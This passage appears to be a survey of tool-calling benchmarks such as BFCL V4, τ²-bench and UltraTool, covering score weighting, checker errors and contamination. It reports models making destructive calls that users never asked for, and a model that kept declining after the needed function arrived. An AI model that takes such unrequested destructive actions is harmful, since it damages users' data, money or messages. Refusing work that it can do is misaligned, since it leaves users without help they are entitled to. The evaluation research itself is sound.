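Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, studied this with Gemma-4-26B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off. In a practice version of the task, it correctly made no changes in about 97% of cases while the function was missing, but it passed only 14% of BFCL's missing-function conversations. Training it only on its response after the function arrived raised the score to 28.3%, while training it only on its response before then lowered the score to 9.5%. The model had mostly learned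 to decline, and it kept declining after the function arrived. A low score on this set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents tools or misuses the wrong ones.

In the missing-parameter set, the user supplies the missing value one turn later, and the typical failure is to change something before it arrives. According to EvalScope, user messages in the long-context set are almost exactly as long as those in the base set, so the additional text must come from elsewhere, probably from what the functions return.

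Kovalenko and Redchych ran 13 models through all four sets. Llama-xLAM-2-8B in this table is a small open model that its developers trained for function calling:

| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
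| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 |

A conversation fails if any turn fails, so these scores are lower than the models' success rates on single turns. If errors are independent, Sonnet's 71.5% over 3.7 turns per conversation corresponds to about 91% per turn. The missing-function and missing-parameter sets add one turn to each conversation, which at 91% would lower the score to about 65%. Sonnet's missing-function score is close to that, but its missing-parameter score is ten points lower, so waiting for the user to supply a value seems harder for it than an ordinary turn.

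Small differences in the table mean little. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open model twice under practically equivalent conditions, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

### What the state check misses

A state check compares only outcomes, so a model can pass even if it deletes a file and then recreates it, or reads the same inbox four times. The checker also skips private data, such as the file system's current folder, so a model can move to the wrong folder without penalty unless a later call exposes the mistake.

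To measure what this hides, Kovalenko and Redchych labeled 24 of the 128 functions as destructive, meaning they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act physically. They then replayed the models' logged calls and failed any conversation that contained a destructive call the user hadn't asked for, or a repeated call that changed something twice.

Llama-xLAM-2-8B's base score dropped from 77.0 to 62.5, while Sonnet's dropped from 71.5 to 69.0, which put Sonnet ahead. Four annotators, two of them language models, disagreed about some labels, such as whether pressing a brake pedal is destructive. The choice of labels changed the number of violations a lot, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score dropped by 14.0 to 14.5 points with every version of the labels.

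In 322 of the 734 reference turns in the base set, the reference makes a destructive call without asking for confirmation. Because the user is scripted, a model that asks "Shall I delete it?" gets no answer, makes no call and fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simple program that answers such questions. Haiku's average rose by 4.4 points, but models that rarely ask questions gained nothing, and neither did some that ask often.

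Almost none of the questions were requests for permission. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. But a user who writes "delete this file" has already given permission, and many people would find a second request annoying, so destructive calls that nobody asked for are better evidence of carelessness than missing confirmations.

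### Web search in BFCL's fourth version

The web-search questions give the model one function that searches and one that opens a page. Each question hides a chain of facts, and the model has to find them in order. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, follow one question step by step. It asks who is headmaster of the secondary school attended by the president of the country with the world's largest chicken-shaped building:

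1. The building is in the Philippines.
2. The president is Bongbong Marcos.
3. Marcos went to Worth School in England.
4. The headmaster is Stuart McPherson.

They ran the question on the live web and on a fixed set of saved pages. With the saved pages, the model opened the school's website and found the answer. On the live web, the school's site repeatedly blocked the model's program, so the model turned to other sources, some of which named McPherson's announced successor. It eventually searched for McPherson by name, couldn't confirm that he was still headmaster, and ran out of steps.

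The project's announcement, as copied by G-REPA, lists error recovery as a subject of BFCL's fourth version, and models meet many errors on the live web. This model did most of what a careful person would do, but its score shows only a failure. Also, once the successor takes over, a model that names the current headmaster will be marked wrong.

The gold answer can also be a problem, as in two other questions. One depends on who was China's richest person in April 2025 according to Forbes. The gold answer is Zhang Yiming, but the model repeated the name Zhong Shanshan from a search result. The other depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones, which is Rochester, New York, in the gold answer. The live search results pointed to Endicott, so the model looked for the wife of Endicott's mayor instead.

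Zhu and colleagues compared three conditions for two models:

| Model | BFCL's own program, live web | Zhu and colleagues' program, live web | Zhu and colleagues' program, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |

Part of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 34.5-point gain must come from an easier search, not just from avoiding website failures. The saved pages come from the benchmark's own reference sources, so they contain few false leads, and they are much shorter than live pages. One saved record has 176 characters, while a live Wikipedia page from the same question has about 13,000, many of them in menus. Four other models scored between 68.0 (Qwen3-235B) and 86.5 (Gemini 3 Flash), apparently also with saved pages.

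Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12-point gain on the live web came from the program around the model. On one question in BFCL's program, the model stopped after three searches and answered "I do not know", the fallback answer in BFCL's prompt. It solved the same question in Zhu and colleagues' program, where a plain-text reply doesn't end the run. The two programs also differed in several other ways, so it is unclear how much this difference contributed to the gain.

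### Memory in BFCL's fourth version

The memory tests check whether a model can store information in one session and use it in a later one. *TriAxialKV* (2026) lists the three kinds of store: a key-value store that holds entries under names, a vector store that finds entries by similarity of meaning, and a summary that the model keeps rewriting.

According to the instructions that *PORA* (2026) gives its models for these tests, the core memory has seven slots of under 300 characters each and the archive has 50. When the core memory is full, adding an entry fails. The model then has to choose an entry to remove without knowing what the later questions will be. It can also clear the whole memory, but this deletes everything stored there.

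Chen and colleagues trace one failure to a negation lost in storage. If a model shortens "not married" to "married" to save space, it will later retrieve the note correctly but give a wrong answer, and nothing in the note will reveal the mistake.

These are scores for three models without special training on the memory tests. The first is an unreleased model that Salesforce built on Qwen3-235B:

| Model | Key-value store | Vector store | Summary |
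|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's xLAM model | 11.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 36.8 | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.5 | 16.2 | 48.4 |

The first two rows are from Chen and colleagues, and the third is from *TriAxialKV*. All three models did best with the summary, and their scores with it were almost the same despite their very different sizes. A summary is short enough to include whole in the prompt, so the model may not need to look anything up.

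Chen and colleagues then trained the xLAM model only on its responses when the memory was full. The model's key-value score rose from 11.5 to 41.9, although they ran the final test only once. Evidently, many of the failures happened while the model was storing information. BFCL doesn't show this, because it scores only the final answer.

*VehicleMemBench* (2026) also requires the model to act on what it remembers. It gives a model in a simulated car several days of conversations with more than one user, followed by a request. To fulfill the request, the model has to recall the right information and make the right call to the car's functions.

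### Longer tasks and results that change the plan

BFCL's multi-turn tests are short, with 5.7 reference calls per conversation, and the user's messages split these calls into groups of one or two. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, the messages also state every value the model needs, so the model seldom has to choose between actions based on a call's result.

τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark, has longer tasks. The model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. It talks to a customer played by another language model, must follow the company's written policies, and uses functions that change a database. Zhu and colleagues ran it in their own program and compared the results with the published ones:

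| Model | Domain | Published score | Score in Zhu and colleagues' program | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | airline | 63.8 | 40.0 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | shop | 81.1 | 45.6 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | telecom | 96.2 | 85.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | airline | 48.7 | 26.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | shop | 61.4 | 40.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | telecom | 48.9 | 69.3 | 18.9 |

If every step had to be right, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need about 99.5% accuracy per step to succeed on 85.1% of tasks with 34.6 steps. It more likely makes mistakes and corrects them, which it cannot do in a benchmark with one-shot answers.

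The program around the model changed the scores by as much as 35 points, raising some and lowering others. A score on this kind of benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the program. Both models are well behind today's best.

*CaveAgent* (2026) describes how such tasks go wrong. With ordinary tool calls, the open model Kimi K2 completed 71 of the 114 shop tasks. The study examined 24 of its failures, chosen because the same model solved those tasks when it called tools in a different way. In nine of them, the model looked up what it needed but never took the final action, such as a return or a cancellation. In four, it searched only part of the data, for example by checking one recent order when the right one was elsewhere. A checker that tested only whether each call was well formed would probably have found little wrong with these runs.

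ToolSandbox, as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, adds conditions that the user doesn't mention. For example, a phone may need a signal before it can send a message, and the model has to find that out. ToolSandbox also gives credit for milestones, so a model that fails at the last step scores higher than one that fails at the first.

### Errors, undoing and irreversible actions

Errors are common in BFCL's multi-turn tests. On the base set alone, Sonnet 5.5 made 86 calls that failed and Haiku 5.5 made 103. A model that recovers from its errors still passes, but BFCL has no score for recovery, so the result doesn't show whether a model avoided errors or was good at correcting them. API-Bank is stricter, since it counts an exception in a tool's code as an error in the call. *AgentAbstain* includes tools that fail, but it tests only whether the agent stops and says so. Trying again makes more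 sense when a service is briefly unavailable.

Undoing a wrong call is different from recovering from a failed one, because the wrong call has already taken effect. BFCL has functions for canceling orders and deleting messages, but its tests don't start from a mistake that the model has to repair. Its state check also treats a repaired mistake the same as a correct first attempt, because both leave the same state. That is fair for a file that the model deleted and restored, but not for a message, which somebody may have read before the model deleted it.

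According to Kovalenko and Redchych, AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark with nine simulated apps, runs unit tests on the final database, which also catch unintended changes. The tests penalize an agent that leaves such changes behind but don't separately reward one that cleans up.

For irreversible actions, *CAREFUL-Bench* is the most direct test here, because it uses BFCL's own conversations and doesn't change the official score. The Model Context Protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In the same paper, Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether such marks help by adding them to the schemas of all 128 functions. None of the eight models improved measurably, and five made more unrequested destructive calls. The prompt didn't tell the models to take the marks into account, so an explicit instruction might still help. Until someone tests that, developers have little reason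 to rely on the marks alone to prevent harm.

Every additional step also costs money, because the program sends the whole conversation to the model again. In a full run of BFCL's multi-turn tests, Haiku 5.5 read about 68 tokens for each one it wrote. Unnecessary steps accounted for about 15% of its input on the base set, but BFCL's accuracy scores don't reflect that cost.

### Tools that change

Developers rename parameters, withdraw functions and change the format of results while people are using their tools. BFCL's missing-function set comes closest to testing this, because it adds a function partway through the conversation. The wording of the message that announces the new function affects scores. When Chen and colleagues replaced BFCL's message with "I adjusted things on my end", which doesn't mention functions, Gemma-4-26B's score fell from 14.0% to 9.5%.

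Adding a function is the easiest change for a model to handle, because everything it has learned about the other functions still holds. Renaming a parameter is harder, because the model's earlier calls become misleading examples. BFCL's simulated systems would make such a test easy to build, since developers could rename a parameter between two turns and leave the expected state unchanged.

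## What an overall score shows and what it hides

Most people see these benchmarks as a single score next to a model's name. To conclude from a score of 76 that a model uses tools well, a reader has to assume that the average weights the abilities sensibly, that the checker marks answers correctly, that the model hasn't trained on something very close to the test, and that different people ran the test in the same way. Each of these assumptions fails at least some of the time.

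### UltraTool's nine columns

Huang and colleagues test six abilities in UltraTool but average nine columns to get the overall score. Noticing a missing tool, judging whether a step needs a tool and choosing a tool each have a global and a local column, while planning, creating a tool and filling in parameters have one column each. Choosing a tool therefore counts for 22% of the overall score and filling in its parameters for 11%.

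The table compares the published scores with two alternatives. The first averages each ability's global and local scores, then gives each of the six abilities equal weight. The second also weights the abilities equally but uses only the local scores.

| Model | Data | Published | Six equal weights | Local scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 76.04 | 76.08 | 80.70 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Chinese | 8.29 | 10.61 | 11.59 |
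| Qwen-72B | English | 62.94 | 63.41 | 69.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | 58.90 | 60.43 | 68.80 |
| Qwen-7B | English | 30.33 | 32.31 | 38.56 |
| Vicuna-7B | English | 30.19 | 33.41 | 39.29 |

Equal weights barely change GPT-4's overall score. LLaMA2-7B's score rises because planning, the only area where it does respectably, counts for more. Vicuna-7B overtakes Qwen-7B, but the two were already almost tied.

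Leaving out the global scores, which count a sample only if every step is right, cuts Qwen-72B's lead over GPT-3.5 from 4 points to 0.3. Nearly all of the lead came from one column, the English global score for judging whether each step needs a tool. GPT-3.5 judged 76.29% of individual steps correctly but got every step right in only 15.20% of samples, compared with 49.00% for Qwen-72B. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether a user needs the whole plan to be right.

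A model that reproduced every reference answer would score about 96 overall, not 100, because the judge gives even the reference answers only 8 out of 10 for planning and tool creation.

The main problem with an average, whatever its weights, is that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. On the Chinese data, Qwen-14B filled in parameters slightly better than Mistral-7B (61.10 against 59.68) but scored 18 points lower overall, mostly because it chose the right tool for only 19.73% of the steps, against 74.70% for Mistral-7B. If a developer's own software picks the tool and the model only fills in the parameters, the overall score ranks these two models in the wrong order.

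### BFCL's five groups

BFCL's fourth version has the opposite imbalance, with most of the weight on the fewest items. According to EvalScope, the overall score is

0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

The "agentic" category covers the web search and memory tests. "Live" covers single requests that users contributed, and "non-live" covers single requests that experts wrote. "Hallucination" covers items where no tool fits. The Berkeley group's package page doesn't list the weights, so the ones given here come from EvalScope's description.

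Suppose model A is ten points better than model B on everything that takes a single request, and fifteen points worse on the rest:

| Group | Items | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 665 | 40% | 40 | 55 |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | 45 | 60 |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | 85 | 75 |
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | 95 | 85 |
| Hallucination | 1,124 | 10% | 90 | 80 |
| **Overall, with BFCL's weights** | | | **56.5** | **64.0** |
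| **Overall, if every item counted equally** | | | **76.2** | **73.4** |

Model A wins three of the five groups and 71% of the items, but loses overall by 7.5 points. If every item counted equally, it would win by nearly 3 points. Both rankings are valid. BFCL's weights suit a developer building an agent that works for many steps, while model A is probably the better choice for someone who wants a model to turn a sentence into one database call.

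(The items add up to 5,090 and not 5,106 because EvalScope's notes leave one category of 16 items out of the final score.)

On average, an agentic item in BFCL carries about seven times as much weight as a single-request item, so the least stable part of the benchmark has the most weight. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, using a different program and saved pages changed one model's web-search score by almost 20 points. If web search makes up half of the agentic group, that would change the overall score by almost 4 points, which could easily move a model several places on a leaderboard.

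The averages within the groups are also calculated differently. In a GitHub discussion, *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, the Berkeley group explained that it weights the live categories by their number of items so that the summary reflects what people actually ask for. As a result, 78% of the live score comes from items with one call and several tools to choose from, and only 3% from items with parallel calls. The non-live score is apparently a plain average of four categories, two of which consist of parallel calls, so parallel calls make up half of that score.

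*GenesisFunc* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares live scores calculated by different rules. Its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model has 83.78, the plain average of four categories, while the much larger Qwen3-32B has 81.13, which is weighted by items. With the same weighting, the smaller model would score about 82.1, and its lead would fall from 2.7 points to about 1. The same mix-up affects Llama-3.1-8B, which has 59.96 in the table but would have 70.76 if weighted by items.

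### Wrong verdicts

A score also depends on whether the checker judges each answer correctly. The Berkeley group has corrected BFCL's gold answers for parallel calls at least twice, according to release notes copied on SourceForge. The live data has changed too. It had 41 items in which a tool fits and the model should make some call, according to the GitHub discussion, but EvalScope's current data has 16. The total is still 2,251, so the group must have moved 25 items to other categories, 9 of them apparently to the one where no tool fits. These corrections improve the benchmark, but scores from before and after them aren't strictly comparable.

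*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of recent versions of BFCL. The team ran the open model MiniMax-M2.7 on 200 tasks from BFCL's fourth version, and experts read the full record of each task to decide whether the model had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with BFCL's scoring on 40 of the 200 tasks. Given the sample size, the true rate of disagreement for this model is probably between 15% and 26%.

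They looked more closely at 50 multi-turn conversations, of which BFCL passed 25 and failed 25. In 20 of the failures, the final state of the simulated system didn't match the reference, and in the other 5 the model gave an empty response to a turn. Some of the 20 were real failures, in which the model had left out a required action. In others, the difference was irrelevant to the task or only a matter of punctuation, or the run ended before the model could correct an earlier mistake.

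Whether such errors matter for a ranking depends on which way they go. Suppose the checker fails a share a of the good runs and passes a share b of the bad ones. A model that truly succeeds with probability p then scores

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If a checker fails 20% of correct answers and passes 20% of incorrect ones, models that actually succeed on 90% and 70% of tasks score 74 and 62. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The ranking can also change if the checker is stricter with some models than with others, for instance because they punctuate differently or tend to ask questions first. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many of BFCL's 40 errors were wrongful failures, and they audited only one model on BFCL, so their audit can't show whether correcting the errors would change the ranking.

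The 20% figure itself calls for a little caution. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and reports that its verdicts agree with the experts 95.5% of the time, although on different tasks and with different models. The paper also contains slips. For instance, its main example of a wrong gold answer is about flight reservations but is listed under the shop tasks of τ²-bench.

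In one example, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the model answered $708. The checker required a reply containing "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was canceling. The model failed even though it had made every expected call and left the database in the right state.

Correcting gold answers also takes some care. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on a system that chooses a model for each request, reports mistakes in Confetti, a set of 506 conversations with function calls. GPT-5 checked every gold answer and suggested corrections, and a person then accepted, declined or rewrote each one. Without the human review, the corrected answers would reflect GPT-5's opinion, and models that answer like GPT-5 would have an advantage.

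### Training on the test's own tools

BFCL's test data is public, so developers can train on it or on very similar data, deliberately or not. The project's roadmap, as copied by G-REPA, includes plans for metrics for contamination (test material that ends up in training data).

*GenesisFunc* is useful here because its training data overlaps with the test openly. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 tools from BFCL's own evaluation set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new conversations around them, five per tool by default. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the result. The model had therefore practiced with many of the test's tools, though with different requests. To see whether the gains carried over, they also tested it on API-Bank and on ACEBench, a 2025 benchmark of tool use:

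| Model | BFCL (single requests) | API-Bank | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.20 | 55.56 | 70.79 |
| GenesisFunc-8B | 88.55 | 64.79 | 78.64 |
| GenesisFunc-8B, with ACEBench's tools in the training data | 87.89 | 65.11 | 81.87 |
| ToolACE-8B | 85.89 | 56.21 | 35.65 |

The model improved by 5 points on BFCL, or about 4.5 with the correct weights, and by 9 and 8 points on the two benchmarks whose tools it had never seen. So it learned something general about calling tools.

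The third row shows the effect of knowing the tools. When Xu and colleagues added ACEBench's tools to the training data, the ACEBench score rose by 3.2 points and the other two scores each changed by less than one point. Familiarity with the tools therefore adds about three points for a model of this size. That is small compared with the gains from good training data, but larger than many of the gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

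*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports similar transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct calls instead of having the model imitate examples. The model scored more than 20 points higher than its base model on API-Bank and more than 30 points higher on ACEBench.

ToolACE-8B shows that a good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The model is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on a large synthetic dataset. It beats Qwen3-8B on BFCL but gets half of Qwen3-8B's score on ACEBench. It does well on ACEBench's normal tasks (70.30) but gets 1.00 on the special ones, where the model should point out a problem with the request or the tools. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.60 on those before the fine-tuning. The model may have learned to call a tool no matter what, or its answers may not have had the form that ACEBench expects, but the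 score doesn't show which.

Format alone can cause a collapse like this. In *STAR* (2026), the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored very poorly on ACEBench after ordinary fine-tuning because it had learned to write calls in JSON and couldn't switch to ACEBench's Python-like notation. Training that combined imitation of a larger model with reinforcement learning avoided the problem.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares the errors of three models, one trained on the study's own data and the others on two public datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. On BFCL's 240 items where no tool fits, they wrongly made a call 17, 11 and 6 times. For example, one model called a tool that searches for lawsuits when asked to "find out about traffic laws in Texas". On the items that need several calls with several tools, the model trained on ToolACE data made the wrong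 number of calls 36% of the time, usually too few, and failed about 45% of the items in all. Yet ToolACE-8B scored 93% on the same category in *GenesisFunc*. Evidently, we can infer little about a model's errors from the name of its training set without knowing how it was trained.

The strangest results are in BFCL's multi-turn tests. *APIGen-MT* (2025) trained a family of models, called xLAM-2, on simulated conversations between an agent and a user. These were the scores on the public leaderboard in April 2025:

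| Model | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| xLAM-2, 70 billion parameters | 75.12 |
| xLAM-2, 8 billion | 69.25 |
| xLAM-2, 3 billion | 56.00 |
| xLAM-2, 1 billion | 43.12 |
| GPT-4o, in function-calling mode | 41 |
| o1 | 36 |

The multi-turn score partly measures how familiar a model is with the form of the test. The xLAM-2 models were trained on the kind of conversation the test uses, and the larger ones became very good at it. This training is legitimate and may be just what a developer with similar tasks needs, but it doesn't make a model with one billion parameters a better agent than o1, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

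### One name for many tests

Even a correct BFCL score may come from a different test than the reader expects, because BFCL can run a model in two modes. In native function calling, the developer passes the schemas through a special field and gets back a structured call. In prompt mode, the schemas go into the prompt as ordinary text, and a program extracts the call from the model's reply. The right mode depends on the model, and EvalScope uses native mode unless the user changes a setting.

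Native mode also needs a parser that matches the notation the model learned. With the wrong parser, a model could make every call correctly and still fail every item. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the parser used for each model on BFCL's third version. Velvet's developers had reportedly trained their models to call tools, but the study couldn't determine which notation the models had learned.

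The software version also matters. EvalScope's instructions specify the Berkeley group's package from October 2025, while the group's own page offers one from March 2026, so two people who run "BFCL V4" this year may be running different code.

Incomplete runs can distort the overall score more. The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page warns that the summary columns count any category a user didn't run as zero. Someone who skips the agentic tests, perhaps to avoid paying for a search service, would see an overall score of 42 for a model that gets 70 on everything else. Missing items within a category can instead raise the score. With the partial evaluation option, the program silently skips them and averages the rest, so a run that crashes on the longest conversations may score higher.

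Repeating a run also changes the score. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a different benchmark with 95 tasks and a language model as judge. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They attribute this to variation in both the model and the judge. But if a model has a 69.4% chance of passing each of 95 tasks, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so scores on a set this small would be noisy even with a perfect judge. BFCL has only 100 web-search questions, so a difference of a few points there means little.

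API-Bank scores can change a lot depending on how the test is run and scored. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported 70.00% for GPT-4 at the hardest level. In *GenesisFunc*, Xu and colleagues report 35.21% at that level for GPT-4o, a newer model, and no more than 51.11% for any model in their table. GPT-4o can't be half as good as GPT-4, so the two teams must have run or scored the level differently. Xu and colleagues also give API-Bank's three levels equal weight in the average, which gives GPT-4o 51.45%. Weighting the levels by their number of dialogues would give it about 64%.

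Results on ACEBench vary in the same way. *GenesisFunc* reports that Qwen3-8B scores 64.90 on the normal tasks, while *STAR* reports 72.90. This 8-point gap is nearly as large as the gain that Xu and colleagues report from their training.

### Where the five benchmarks stand in 2026

BFCL is still the most widely used of the five, but researchers use the name for quite different tests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for example, reports "BFCL v4" results from 309 items in eight single-request categories, leaving out multi-turn conversations, web search, memory and items where no tool fits. It also uses its own scoring program, which requires every needed call to be present and correct but, as described, doesn't penalize extra calls. Under BFCL's own rules, an extra call fails the item.

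| Work | What it ran | Share of V4's overall weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | a simplified set of single calls | none, since V4 no longer has this category |
| Xu and colleagues | live and non-live single requests | 20% |
| *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* | a sample of the same groups | 20% |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | all multi-turn conversations | 30% |
| Zhu and colleagues | web search | part of the agentic 40% |
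| *STAR* | the whole third version | 60% |

None of these studies gives a full BFCL V4 score, so readers can't use their results to place the models on the current leaderboard. Readers can still compare models within one study if it tested them the same way.

Researchers now use the other four benchmarks mostly to compare training methods or prompts. In 2026, Xu and colleagues used API-Bank to check whether training carries over to unfamiliar tools, a sensible use for an older benchmark with its own tools. They cited UltraTool but didn't test on it. Studies from 2025 used MetaTool and Seal-Tools to test models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4-Turbo.

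Most of this recent work is about small open models, because university and company researchers can train them. The newest commercial models it covers are Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Kovalenko and Redchych ran only on the multi-turn tests. This work therefore gives no good estimate of how the strongest current models would do on all of V4.

For the same reason, old low scores are a poor guide to what current models can't do. For example, what Patil and colleagues wrote in 2025 about memory and long conversations applied to the models of that time. On Zhu and colleagues' web-search test, Gemini 3 Flash already scores 8 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently with the same saved pages.
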